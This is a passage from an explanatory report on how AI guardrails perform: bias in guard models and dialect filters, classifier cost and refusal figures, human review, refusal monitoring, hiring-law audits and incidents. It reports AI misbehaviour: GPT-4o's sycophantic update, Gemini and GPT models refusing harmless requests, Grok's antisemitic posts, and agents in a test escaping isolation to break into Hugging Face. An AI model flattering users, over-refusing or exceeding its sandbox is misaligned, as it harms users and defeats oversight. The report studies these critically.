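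An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025) was less successful. They removed race from two smaller models in a similar way and cut the bias by about half, but the edit transferred poorly to differently worded prompts, as Karvonen and Marks report. Later work also shows that an edit can steer a model without erasing the original information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) changed the gender represented in Llama 2 7B, an old model, and then trained new probes to detect the original gender. After several common edits, the probes could still recover it 89% to 99% of the time. The paper's own method lowered this to 63%, but it also made probes 6.7 points less accurate at recovering a person's profession. This was not a hiring test, so it doesn't contradict the earlier success, but a model that retains the information might still use it in an untested task.

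Of the three remedies, removing names and editing activations have continued to work in realistic tasks, while instructions have not. A city that rents its model would depend on the provider to edit activations, as it would for probes. Karvonen and Marks tested only hiring decisions, with two races and two genders, and did not test dialect.

### Guardrails that flag some groups more often

A deployer who removes bias from the main model can reintroduce it with a biased guardrail. Sap and colleagues (2019), among others, found that content moderation systematically flagged African American English as offensive (cited in Kim, Choi and Kim, *Not Safe for All*, 2026).

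*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent study of guard models. The researchers took sentences from Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, and identified those that mentioned a gender or a region of origin. Three guard models of similar size then labelled each sentence safe or unsafe. All three flagged sentences mentioning transgender people more often than those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender), and sentences mentioning women more often than those mentioning men.

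| Guard model | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The rates are high partly because Stranisci and colleagues compared identity groups only among 72,659 sentences that at least one of four older filters had flagged. Developers use these filters, which include a list of sexual words and a list of slurs, to clean training data. Of another 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guard marked only 1.5% to 4.2% as unsafe. The researchers did not compare identity groups in this second set, so the gaps in the table don't show how the guards treat ordinary text.

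This was also not a paired test, since the sentences about different groups differed in other ways. The list of sexual words matched 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. A guard that reacted only to these words, flagging 88% of the sentences that matched the list and 1% of the rest regardless of identity, would flag about 43% of the cisgender sentences and 68% of the transgender ones. These are almost exactly Qwen3Guard's rates. The same calculation can account for MD-Judge's gap. For Llama Guard, it gives at most 34% for the transgender sentences, so at least four percentage points of Llama Guard's gap must have another cause.

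Vocabulary may therefore explain most of the difference, but the difference can still cause harm. Stranisci and colleagues point out that word lists of this kind also catch sex education and other innocent text. A guard that relies on the same words will block people who need to use them. The comparison by region needs more caution. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central America and 6.5% of those that mentioned Western Europe, but the list of sexual words matched 99.3% of the Central American sentences, so this sample is unlikely to represent what people usually write about the region.

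To check whether the flags were right, two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 91.3% of what the guards flagged. One example, which Qwen3Guard had marked as controversial, described how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. The students agreed on 85% of the answers. Because they usually wanted to keep a sentence, they would have agreed on about 72% by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was a moderate 0.46.

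The 91.3% figure is not a false-positive rate for guardrails in use, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guards disagreed, and such cases are harder than average. They also asked whether to remove a text from a training collection, where keeping one bad sentence does little harm. The students would have kept an advertisement for call girls because deleting it might leave sex workers unrepresented. A city could accept that reasoning for a training collection and still not want its helpline to send the advertisement to a tenant.

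### Dialect in image filters

Kim and colleagues ran a paired test of guardrail filters for text-to-image software. They took 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts in standard American English and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five other varieties of English. To check the rewrites, they had a second model translate all 23,080 back, and automatic scores for meaning and toxicity hardly changed. The table shows the results for three text filters, including OpenAI's moderation tool.

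| Variety of English | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts caught by LatentGuard | Harmful prompts caught by OpenAI's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano (Mexican American) | 43.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

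The filters showed different biases. NSFW-T blocked many more harmless requests in Chicano and African American English than in standard English, but fewer in Jamaican English. OpenAI's tool missed somewhat more harmful material in most of the dialects. Kim and colleagues describe LatentGuard as over-flagging harmful prompts in dialect, but catching more of them is higher recall, and it is users of standard English who get less protection.

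Unfamiliar spelling does not explain the pattern. The researchers also added random typing errors to the standard prompts until they were as far from the originals as the dialect versions were, as measured by a model that represents texts as points in space. The errors barely changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate, while Chicano English raised it by 28 points. Training data explains the pattern better. When the researchers trained a filter of the same design on standard English alone, its false-positive rates for the dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 points on average. Training on equal amounts of all six varieties eliminated the gap, and training on data with only 1% of examples in dialect reduced it to about a tenth of a point. Real messages would probably be harder for the filter to classify, because the test prompts came from the same automatic rewriting as the training prompts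 and no native speakers checked them.

### How a stricter filter can widen the gap

Take again the guard that blocks 4% of harmless replies in standard English and 12% of those in a dialect, and suppose that it catches 80% of harmful replies. After a dangerous reply gets through, the city lowers the threshold. If the guard's scores follow bell curves of equal width, the change might look like this:

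| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies caught | 80% | 91% |
| Harmless replies blocked, standard English | 4% | 10.5% |
| Harmless replies blocked, dialect | 12% | 25% |
| Gap between the two groups | 8 points | 14.5 points |

With the new, lower threshold, the guard misses fewer than half as many harmful replies, which makes tenants who write in dialect safer. But it also blocks 25% of their useful answers, up from 12%, while the rate for other tenants rises from 4% to 10.5%. The gap widens because the guard gives harmless dialect slightly higher scores, so more of these replies fall between the new threshold and the old one. The change would look like a success if only recall were reported, or if the two groups were compared by ratio, because the ratio falls from 3 to about 2.4 while the gap grows from 8 to 14.5 percentage points.

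The city could set a separate threshold for each dialect, but the software would have to guess each tenant's dialect and treat people differently based on that guess. It could also keep the current threshold and retrain the guard with harmless and harmful examples in the dialects its tenants use, as Kim and colleagues did. If it rents a guard that it cannot retrain, it can use the stricter threshold only for messages about gas and alarms, and have an officer call back any tenant whose answer the guard withholds.

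## Measurements from systems in use

Benchmarks and paired tests use inputs that researchers chose, so they can't show how often a control acts on real users. Measurements on live services can show this, but usually only the company running the service can make them. Also, nobody knows the right verdict for most of the service's traffic.

### A weapons filter on live traffic

Anthropic has published unusually clear figures for one guardrail, its Constitutional Classifiers, which check conversations with its model, Claude, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. For example, the list allows a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Anthropic uses Claude to help turn the list into many examples of allowed and forbidden conversations, then trains the classifiers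 on them.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers had one classifier for requests and another for replies. It increased the computing needed to run Claude by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the refusal figure came from a random sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. In that sample, 0.38 points is only 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could have been zero or twice as large.

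For the January 2026 version, Anthropic switched to a cascade that judges each reply together with the request. A probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, and the software combines the two scores. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company estimated the extra computing at about 1%, but for a different model, Claude Opus 4.

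The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, shows where the savings came from. Judging requests and replies together at first made the checks about 50% more expensive. Engineers then put a cheaper classifier in front, which passed on about a tenth of the traffic, and made the software more efficient. Together these changes cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. Adding probes cut it by a further factor of eight. Applied to the 2025 version's overhead, the changes give

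23.7% × 1.5 / (5.4 × 8) ≈ 0.8%

which is close to Anthropic's estimate.

The paper also says the 0.05% came from a "shadow deployment", so it probably measures how many queries the system would have refused, not how users reacted to refusals. It also cannot show how many dangerous exchanges the classifiers missed. If one exchange in a million sought help with such a weapon, the system would flag about 500 harmless exchanges for each harmful one, even if it missed none of the harmful ones.

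Few other products are likely to get similar results. Anthropic's rules cover a small, clearly defined class of harm, and most users never discuss anything close to it, so even a cautious threshold affects few of them. The helpline's harmless and dangerous messages are both about boilers and alarms, and whether a tenant can safely take out a battery depends on the rest of the message. Anthropic can also read the activations of its own model, Claude, which a city cannot do with a model it rents.

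The result doesn't measure bias either, because a low overall refusal rate can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose 2% of harmless queries were in a dialect, and the system refused 0.5% of those and 0.04% of the rest. The overall rate would still be about 0.05%, but the system would refuse queries in the dialect about 12 times as often as other queries.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

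Some companies publish estimates of how often dangerous situations arise on their services. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures for three kinds of distress. It also reports how an update to GPT-5 affected ChatGPT's replies, counting a reply as poor if it did not fully comply with OpenAI's rules for such conversations.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in poor replies on live traffic | Fall in automated tests | Fall in clinicians' ratings |
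|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 80% | 94% | 42% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people and 0.15% was about 1.2 million, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

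To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like and how the model should respond, had outside clinicians review them, and searched live traffic for matching conversations. The company warns that the figures may change substantially as its methods improve. It also says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations, but the announcement gives neither the system's recall nor its false-positive rate. Without these, outsiders cannot correct the figures as they could correct a guard's flag rate. A false-positive rate of 0.05% would produce the whole message figure for suicide even if no user were suicidal. If recall is low, the system would miss many suicidal users.

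The shares of users are even more sensitive to false positives, because one wrong flag in a week is enough to count a person. If a classifier wrongly flagged one message in 100,000, someone who sent 100 messages a week would have a 0.1% chance of being counted by mistake, which is two-thirds of the reported figure for suicidal planning. The two suicide figures are also defined differently, since the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

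A more serious limitation is that these figures measure rates of distress among users, while a deployer needs to know how often the model replies badly. OpenAI gives only relative changes for replies on live traffic, so a 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI later published an absolute rate for live traffic, but for a different problem, calculator hacking.

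The three measures of improvement also differ. In the automated tests, which use deliberately hard conversations, the share of compliant replies about suicide rose from 77% to 91%, so the share of noncompliant ones fell by 61%, from 23% to 9%. For psychosis and emotional reliance, the clinicians found less than half the improvement measured in the automated tests. Part of the reason may be that the clinicians compared the updated model with GPT-4o, while the other columns compare it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Another possible reason is that OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the model may have learned to follow the guides better than it learned to write replies a psychiatrist would approve of.

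The clinicians' ratings also have limits. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Two reviewers who each rejected half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time.

These measurements did not come from a controlled experiment. Around the same time, OpenAI added access to crisis hotlines, reminders to take breaks and a system that sends sensitive conversations to safer models. The company wrote the definitions, ran the measurements and chose what to publish while a family was blaming ChatGPT for a teenager's suicide.

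### Bias in real conversations

In 2024, OpenAI studied how ChatGPT answers users with different names. Most later experiments on names and dialects have used public résumés, invented patients or prompts that researchers wrote, so they provide less evidence about ordinary conversations.

One reason is the amount of data required. Suppose a harmful stereotype appeared in 10 of every 10,000 replies to one group of users and 15 of every 10,000 to another. Detecting that gap with the usual 80% power would take about 78,000 replies per group. A large chat service collects that many in minutes, but if one in ten of the helpline's messages came from a particular community, the city would need almost four years to collect enough replies to that community. Replaying the same requests under different names would require fewer replies, but outside researchers have no access to the requests.

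Nobody could read that many replies, so a language model would have to judge them, and that model may be biased too. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reports that Törnberg tested 19 models as raters of text and found that they scored sentences in African American English as more toxic and less professional than the same sentences in standard English. A company that measured bias with such a model could find a difference between groups that the model's own bias had created, or miss a real one.

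### Human review in a therapy trial

The most cautious alternative to an automatic check is to have people monitor every conversation. Clinicians did this in a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth, according to the review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Most of the other studies in the review reported no human monitoring.

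In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested a chatbot called Therabot with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. They randomly gave 106 of them access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted its users every day, and they could keep using it for another four weeks without prompts. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as signs of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice.

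About 101 of the 106 people used the chatbot, and they sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in total. Clinicians therefore made about one correction for every 2,000 messages. This count omits any bad replies they overlooked, and they may not have corrected every reply that fell short of good. In tests of earlier versions more than two years before, just over 90% of replies followed good therapeutic practice, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

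Symptoms improved more among Therabot's users than among people on the waiting list. Users' depression symptoms fell by 51% on average. Every user had both the clinicians' supervision and an automatic safeguard, which offered a button to call emergency services or a crisis line when it detected high-risk messages, so the trial cannot show how much harm these measures prevented. Heinz told Dartmouth that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health, and that a study team must be able to intervene, possibly right away.

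Interventions were rare, so whether such supervision can scale depends mainly on how long the reading takes. If a clinician needed a minute to judge each reply, supervising one user would take about 4.3 hours over the trial, compared with the 6.2 hours the user spent on the app. At that rate, supervising a million people who used it equally heavily over four weeks would require about 27,000 full-time clinicians.

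The helpline is small enough for staff to read all 200,000 replies a year, which would take about 3,300 hours, or two full-time jobs. But stopping a bad reply before a tenant sees it requires someone on duty around the clock, which takes at least five people. Two officers could read everything the next working day, which would help the city improve the system but would be too late for a tenant with carbon monoxide in the flat.

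Software can reduce staff work by choosing which conversations people read. In a pilot described in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none of these participants met the study's criteria for being contacted. The workload was manageable, but staff relied on the alert to find people in danger, and reviewing flagged participants could not show whether it had missed anyone. A two-hour wait is also long in an emergency.

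### Refusals measured from outside

Outsiders cannot see a company's traffic, but they can send its models the same requests repeatedly. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues present AI Watchman, a system that does this about every two weeks. It asks each model to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics. The pages stay the same, so a change in refusals must come from the model, its safeguards or chance.

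In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The Chinese model DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. Its average refusal rate on topics politically sensitive in China was about 31%, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. OpenAI's separate moderation tool, which classifies text without repeating it, flagged 2.4% of the pages, mostly for violence. One flagged page was about the car accident that killed members of Joe Biden's family.

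The difference in refusal rates between the two GPT models may have little to do with politics. GPT-4.1 cited the text's length in 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. Without these cases, the rates would be about 1.2% and 1.1%. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was always the real reason, because GPT-4.1 refused one page about the persecution of Uyghurs as too long but repeated more than 380 longer pages.

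The project's main contribution is detecting changes that companies have not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%. Each topic has only about ten pages, so the rise for Israel came from about four newly refused pages and the rise for abortion from two.

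With so few pages, some changes could be random. GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion also rose in September, so Dai and colleagues ran several of the prompts another 100 times each. The model explicitly refused to repeat the page "Abortion" 88 times and failed less obviously the other 12. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although that page had passed in the regular runs. The unrelated control page "Skilled worker" passed every time. If the model had always treated "Abortion" this way, an earlier run would have had only a 12% chance of recording no explicit refusal, so the increase was probably real. The city should likewise send each fixed test message several times before concluding that the model has changed.

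AI Watchman can show that a model's behaviour changed, but not why. Dai and colleagues note that the abortion refusals appeared in the same week as a Texas bill on abortion medication, but present the connection as speculation. The project also uses the companies' programming interfaces instead of the chat apps, and few people ask a chatbot to repeat an encyclopedia page. Its results are therefore evidence about over-refusal on sensitive subjects, but do not measure how often real users receive harmful replies or are refused.

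### New York City's audits of hiring tools

A law can require companies to measure bias that outsiders cannot see. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion, whether or not it contains a language model. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers can use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the result and notify the people the tool assesses. The department has enforced the law since July 2023.

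An independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or how it scores them, and compares the groups using impact ratios, the same kind of figure that the four-fifths rule compares with 80%. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that these audits measure only disparate impact by race and gender. They would not show whether a tool disadvantaged people with disabilities, for example, or was equally inaccurate for everyone.

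Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, which under the city's rules means that the tool's output is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides a conclusion reached in another way. Consumer Reports' *New Research* criticises this arrangement. If a company's website has no audit, an applicant cannot tell whether the company uses no such tool, believes its tool is exempt or is breaking the law.

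In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the audit, which covered July 2023 to June 2025. The city department that enforces the law relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line never reached it because they were misrouted. The department had also reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same bias audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

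If all 17 potential violations were real and included the one that the department found, its review had a recall of about 6% (1 of 17). If some were not real, the true figure could be higher. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which suggests that better procedures could have caught more. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including training staff, routing complaints properly and, where appropriate, asking for demonstrations of the tools. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* expects stronger, more structured enforcement. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* also told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement across the department's work in general.

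The Comptroller's audit measured how well the city enforced the law. It did not test whether the tools were biased or whether the bias audits helped applicants. Measurement can also be incomplete when a city runs its own system. According to City & State (2026), a later report by the Comptroller found that New York relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A helpline that an agency left off its list could escape scrutiny.

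### Missing evidence

Gabani's July 2026 review shows how little companies and researchers have published about these controls in daily operation. It covers 49 sources on language models in trust and safety, the industry's term for protecting users from fraud, abuse and harmful content. Of these, 18 deal with fraud, 14 with moderation and 17 with problems common to both. Some describe working systems, while others are benchmarks or surveys.

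None of the 18 fraud sources reported a clear response time per decision or a monetary cost. None tested calibration, for example whether verdicts with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Four of the 14 moderation sources reported efficiency or costs. Gabani would treat a system as a prototype if it lacks most of the evidence needed for live use.

There is especially little evidence about the people affected. In an additional search covering January 2024 to May 2026, Gabani found no study of how appeals against moderation by language models work or turn out. This gap is serious because appeals are one of the few ways a wrongly blocked user can reveal a false positive. The review also found only one source that dealt directly with drift in fraud detection.

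Companies may be keeping some of this evidence private, since they fear that publishing details would help fraudsters. Gabani also worked alone and searched more deliberately for live moderation systems than for the costs of fraud systems, so the two fields may differ less than they appear to. A brief check in July 2026 found several newer papers that do report calibration, costs or time limits. One describes a guardrail for payment-dispute documents that makes up to five attempts within 20 seconds.

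A randomised comparison could show what a guardrail changes for users, but the randomised trials of chatbots described here made other comparisons. The Therabot trial compared a supervised chatbot with a waiting list. Another trial, reported in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, gave 81 people a version of the chatbot Woebot with generative AI and 79 people a version with fixed rules, which isolated the effect of generative AI but not of a safeguard on it.

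Yew and colleagues, cited by Gabani, trained a small classifier to imitate a large model and tested it on a livestreaming service with an A/B test, in which different users get different versions of a product. The classifier's recall was 67% to 76% at a precision of 80%, but it reduced views of unwanted streams by only 6% to 8%. Existing moderation may already have removed many of the streams, or viewers may have seen them before the classifier acted. The experiment dealt with broadcasts by people, so it does not show how well a guardrail would work on a chatbot's replies.

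The helpline could run its own trial, but a simple one would be hard to justify because it would expose tenants to harmful replies. If 0.12% of drafts were harmful and the guard stopped 80% of them, the city would need about 12,000 replies with the guard and 12,000 without it to detect the difference reliably, and about 15 harmful replies would reach tenants in the unguarded group. The city can use labelled drafts to measure how many harmful replies the guard stops, so it could limit a randomised trial to messages about rent and other low-risk subjects, and compare how often tenants with and without the guard get their problem solved.

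## Incidents and what they show about controls

Companies publish little about how well their controls work, but a public failure can push a company to explain what went wrong. Such an explanation, called a post-mortem, may describe things that no outsider could observe, such as which tests a release passed, though the company still chooses what to disclose. Lawsuits and regulators' letters reveal other details, but their claims about a company's conduct are allegations until a court has ruled on them.

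The table sorts seven incidents by the kind of failure that best explains each one, though several involved more than one kind.

| Type of failure | Incident | Would an ordinary control have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ordinary control | Grok promotes a political theory after an unreviewed prompt change, May 2025 | Yes, a lock on unapproved changes |
| Missing ordinary control | OpenAI's agents break into another company's systems, July 2026 | Probably, if strict network limits had held |
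| Guardrail absent or too weak | Grok posts antisemitic comments, July 2025 | Partly: it could have caught the faulty prompt but not the posts |
| Guardrail absent or too weak | Grok makes sexualised images of real people, early 2026 | Only by switching the feature off |
| Harm visible only across many conversations | A ChatGPT update flatters users, April 2025 | No, but rollback shortened it |
| Guardrail causing harm | Gemini draws inaccurate images of people, February 2024 | Yes, a small set of tests |
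| Warning seen but not acted on | OpenAI bans a future killer's account without telling the police, June 2025 | No, the decision required human judgement |

### Grok's unreviewed prompt change

In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, gave answers that included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change and said someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. According to The Decoder (2025), the change was made in the early hours of 14 May. xAI later reversed it and published Grok's system prompts.

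xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but someone was able to avoid it. Although reviewers often cannot predict the full effect of a prompt change, a second engineer would probably have questioned an instruction that steered a general-purpose chatbot towards one political theory. The missing control was an access restriction in the software that allows a new prompt into use only after a second person has approved it.

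xAI had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February 2025, so whatever it did afterwards had not closed the gap. In May it promised further checks on employees' changes. Publishing the prompts may also help, because outsiders can spot a strange instruction, but only if the published text is everything that the software sends to the model.

### Old instructions and antisemitic posts

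xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, posted several antisemitic comments there on 8 July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler'* reports xAI's explanation that an update to another part of the software brought back a set of retired instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X.

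According to Dataconomy, Grok's old instructions included "tell it like it is" and "reflect the tone and context of the post". A reviewer might have approved both phrases, although the second makes a hateful answer to a hateful post more likely. An automated check would have been more reliable. Before each release, the software could assemble the fixed part of the prompt and not start if it differed at all from the approved text. This would have caught the old instructions whatever their content, because the check requires no judgement about meaning. xAI says it has since removed the old code and rebuilt the system.

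A guard model could have recognised the posts as harmful from their text alone. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that xAI said, on the day the posts appeared, that since learning of them it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Any earlier check before posting was therefore missing or too weak.

xAI also credited X's millions of users with helping it to find problems quickly. A city could not count on such help. The helpline would answer about 365 messages in 16 hours, and most of its replies would have a single reader, who might not know that the advice was wrong.

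### Sexualised images of real people

In early 2026, Arizona's attorney general opened an investigation into reports that people had used Grok to make and spread potentially illegal images, including child sexual abuse imagery. The announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Investigation into X’s AI Chatbot*, also mentions concerns about images made without their subjects' consent. Opening an investigation doesn't establish that the reports are true, and the announcement doesn't estimate how many people were affected.

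A guardrail against sexualised images of real people can examine the request and the picture, but neither shows whether the person pictured consented. Checks on hate speech do not have this problem. Software may also misjudge a young adult's age. A guardrail therefore cannot enforce a rule that permits sexualised pictures with consent. A rule against all sexualised edits of photographs of real people would be workable, though it would block a few legitimate requests.

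Until such a check works, the operator can switch off the editing of photographs of people. This blocks harmless edits too, but deleting images afterwards does little for a victim once other people have copied them.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the most detailed of these post-mortems. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic (too eager to please). Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

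The sycophancy arose in training, when OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

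The update then went through four kinds of check:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of ability, personality and usefulness | Generally good, with no test for sycophancy |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests, mostly for direct harm by malicious users | The update went ahead, but these tests did not cover sycophancy |
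| A trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |

The trial, a staged release, could not have revealed the fault because it measured success in much the same way as the new training signal. If users approve of flattery, training on approval produces more flattery, and the resulting rise in approval looks like an improvement in the trial. A larger trial would have increased confidence in that wrong conclusion.

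Individual replies were also a poor guide to whether the model was flattering users, because praise for a business plan may be deserved. The fault appears only when the model praises bad plans about as often as good ones. Testers can measure this with a paired test, presenting each plan once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's, then comparing the verdicts over many plans. The city could do the same with the boiler message by adding "I think it's just the battery" to one version. If the assistant then blamed the battery more often, it would be dangerously deferring to the user.

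OpenAI trusted the good figures over the testers' unease and released the update, which it now calls the wrong decision. The testers were right this time, but the post-mortem doesn't record how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they doubted most updates, blocking every update they doubted would have stopped many good releases. OpenAI has promised to let such doubts block a release even when the figures look good, to test for sycophancy, and to announce even small updates.

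After the update's release, the ordinary controls worked fairly well. OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days and saw by Sunday, 27 April, that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. Users had the full update for roughly four days, with the worst effects reduced after two.

### Gemini's images of people

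An older case shows how a measure against bias can cause errors. In February 2024, Google suspended the Gemini app's ability to generate images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not produce players of only one ethnicity. The tuning also affected requests for which a range was plainly wrong, such as those about particular historical settings, and some of the images were inaccurate or offensive. Over time, the model also became too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

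Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, doesn't say how much of this tuning was inside the model, so "guardrail" may be a loose term for it. The same mistake can occur in any control against bias, because a measure that removes unjustified differences may also remove ones the user asked for.

Ordinary tests could have caught much of this, because the right result is easier to state here than for most free-text replies. Raghavan's own examples could serve as test cases. A request for "a Black teacher in a classroom" should show a Black teacher, and one for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should show a white veterinarian. Testers also need requests that don't specify a group, which should show a range of people. A team that checked only those requests would have seen the measure working well. Sending the same harmless requests every day would have shown refusals rising as the model grew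 more cautious.

### A warning that did not reach the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's misuse detection systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in connection with violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). The Standard reports that the company banned the account but did not contact the police, because the activity did not meet its threshold of a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". Police say Van Rootselaar killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026.

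OpenAI's automatic check flagged the shooter about eight months before the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). People saw the warning and discussed it. If anything failed, it was the rule for passing the warning on. The ban also had little effect, because the shooter had a second account, as *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* reports.

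OpenAI has since changed its rules, and within weeks of the attack it said that under the new rules it would have sent the content to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

The new rules would have caught this account, but this is weak evidence that they are good, because a rule that reported everyone would also have caught it. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts a year for violent content, and the owner of one of them later attacks somebody. Reporting all 1,000 would give the police the names of 999 people who were never going to attack anyone, some of them novelists or frightened teenagers. These figures are invented, but any rule for reporting users has a false-positive rate as well as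 a recall, and OpenAI's statements about this case cover only one true positive. A report also might not have prevented the attack.

The helpline needs such a rule before its first winter. If a tenant writes that a partner has threatened to kill her, an officer should know whom to call and how quickly, without discussing it first.

### Agents outside their test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was the best-known incident of the second half of the year, and it involved no harmful reply to a user. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

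The failure was in isolation, a form of access control. A guard model that checks replies for hate or self-harm would have had nothing to flag. Ordinary software teams also isolate programs, but those programs do not usually search for ways around the restrictions. OpenAI therefore also needed an alarm for unexpected connections and a person with the authority to stop the test.

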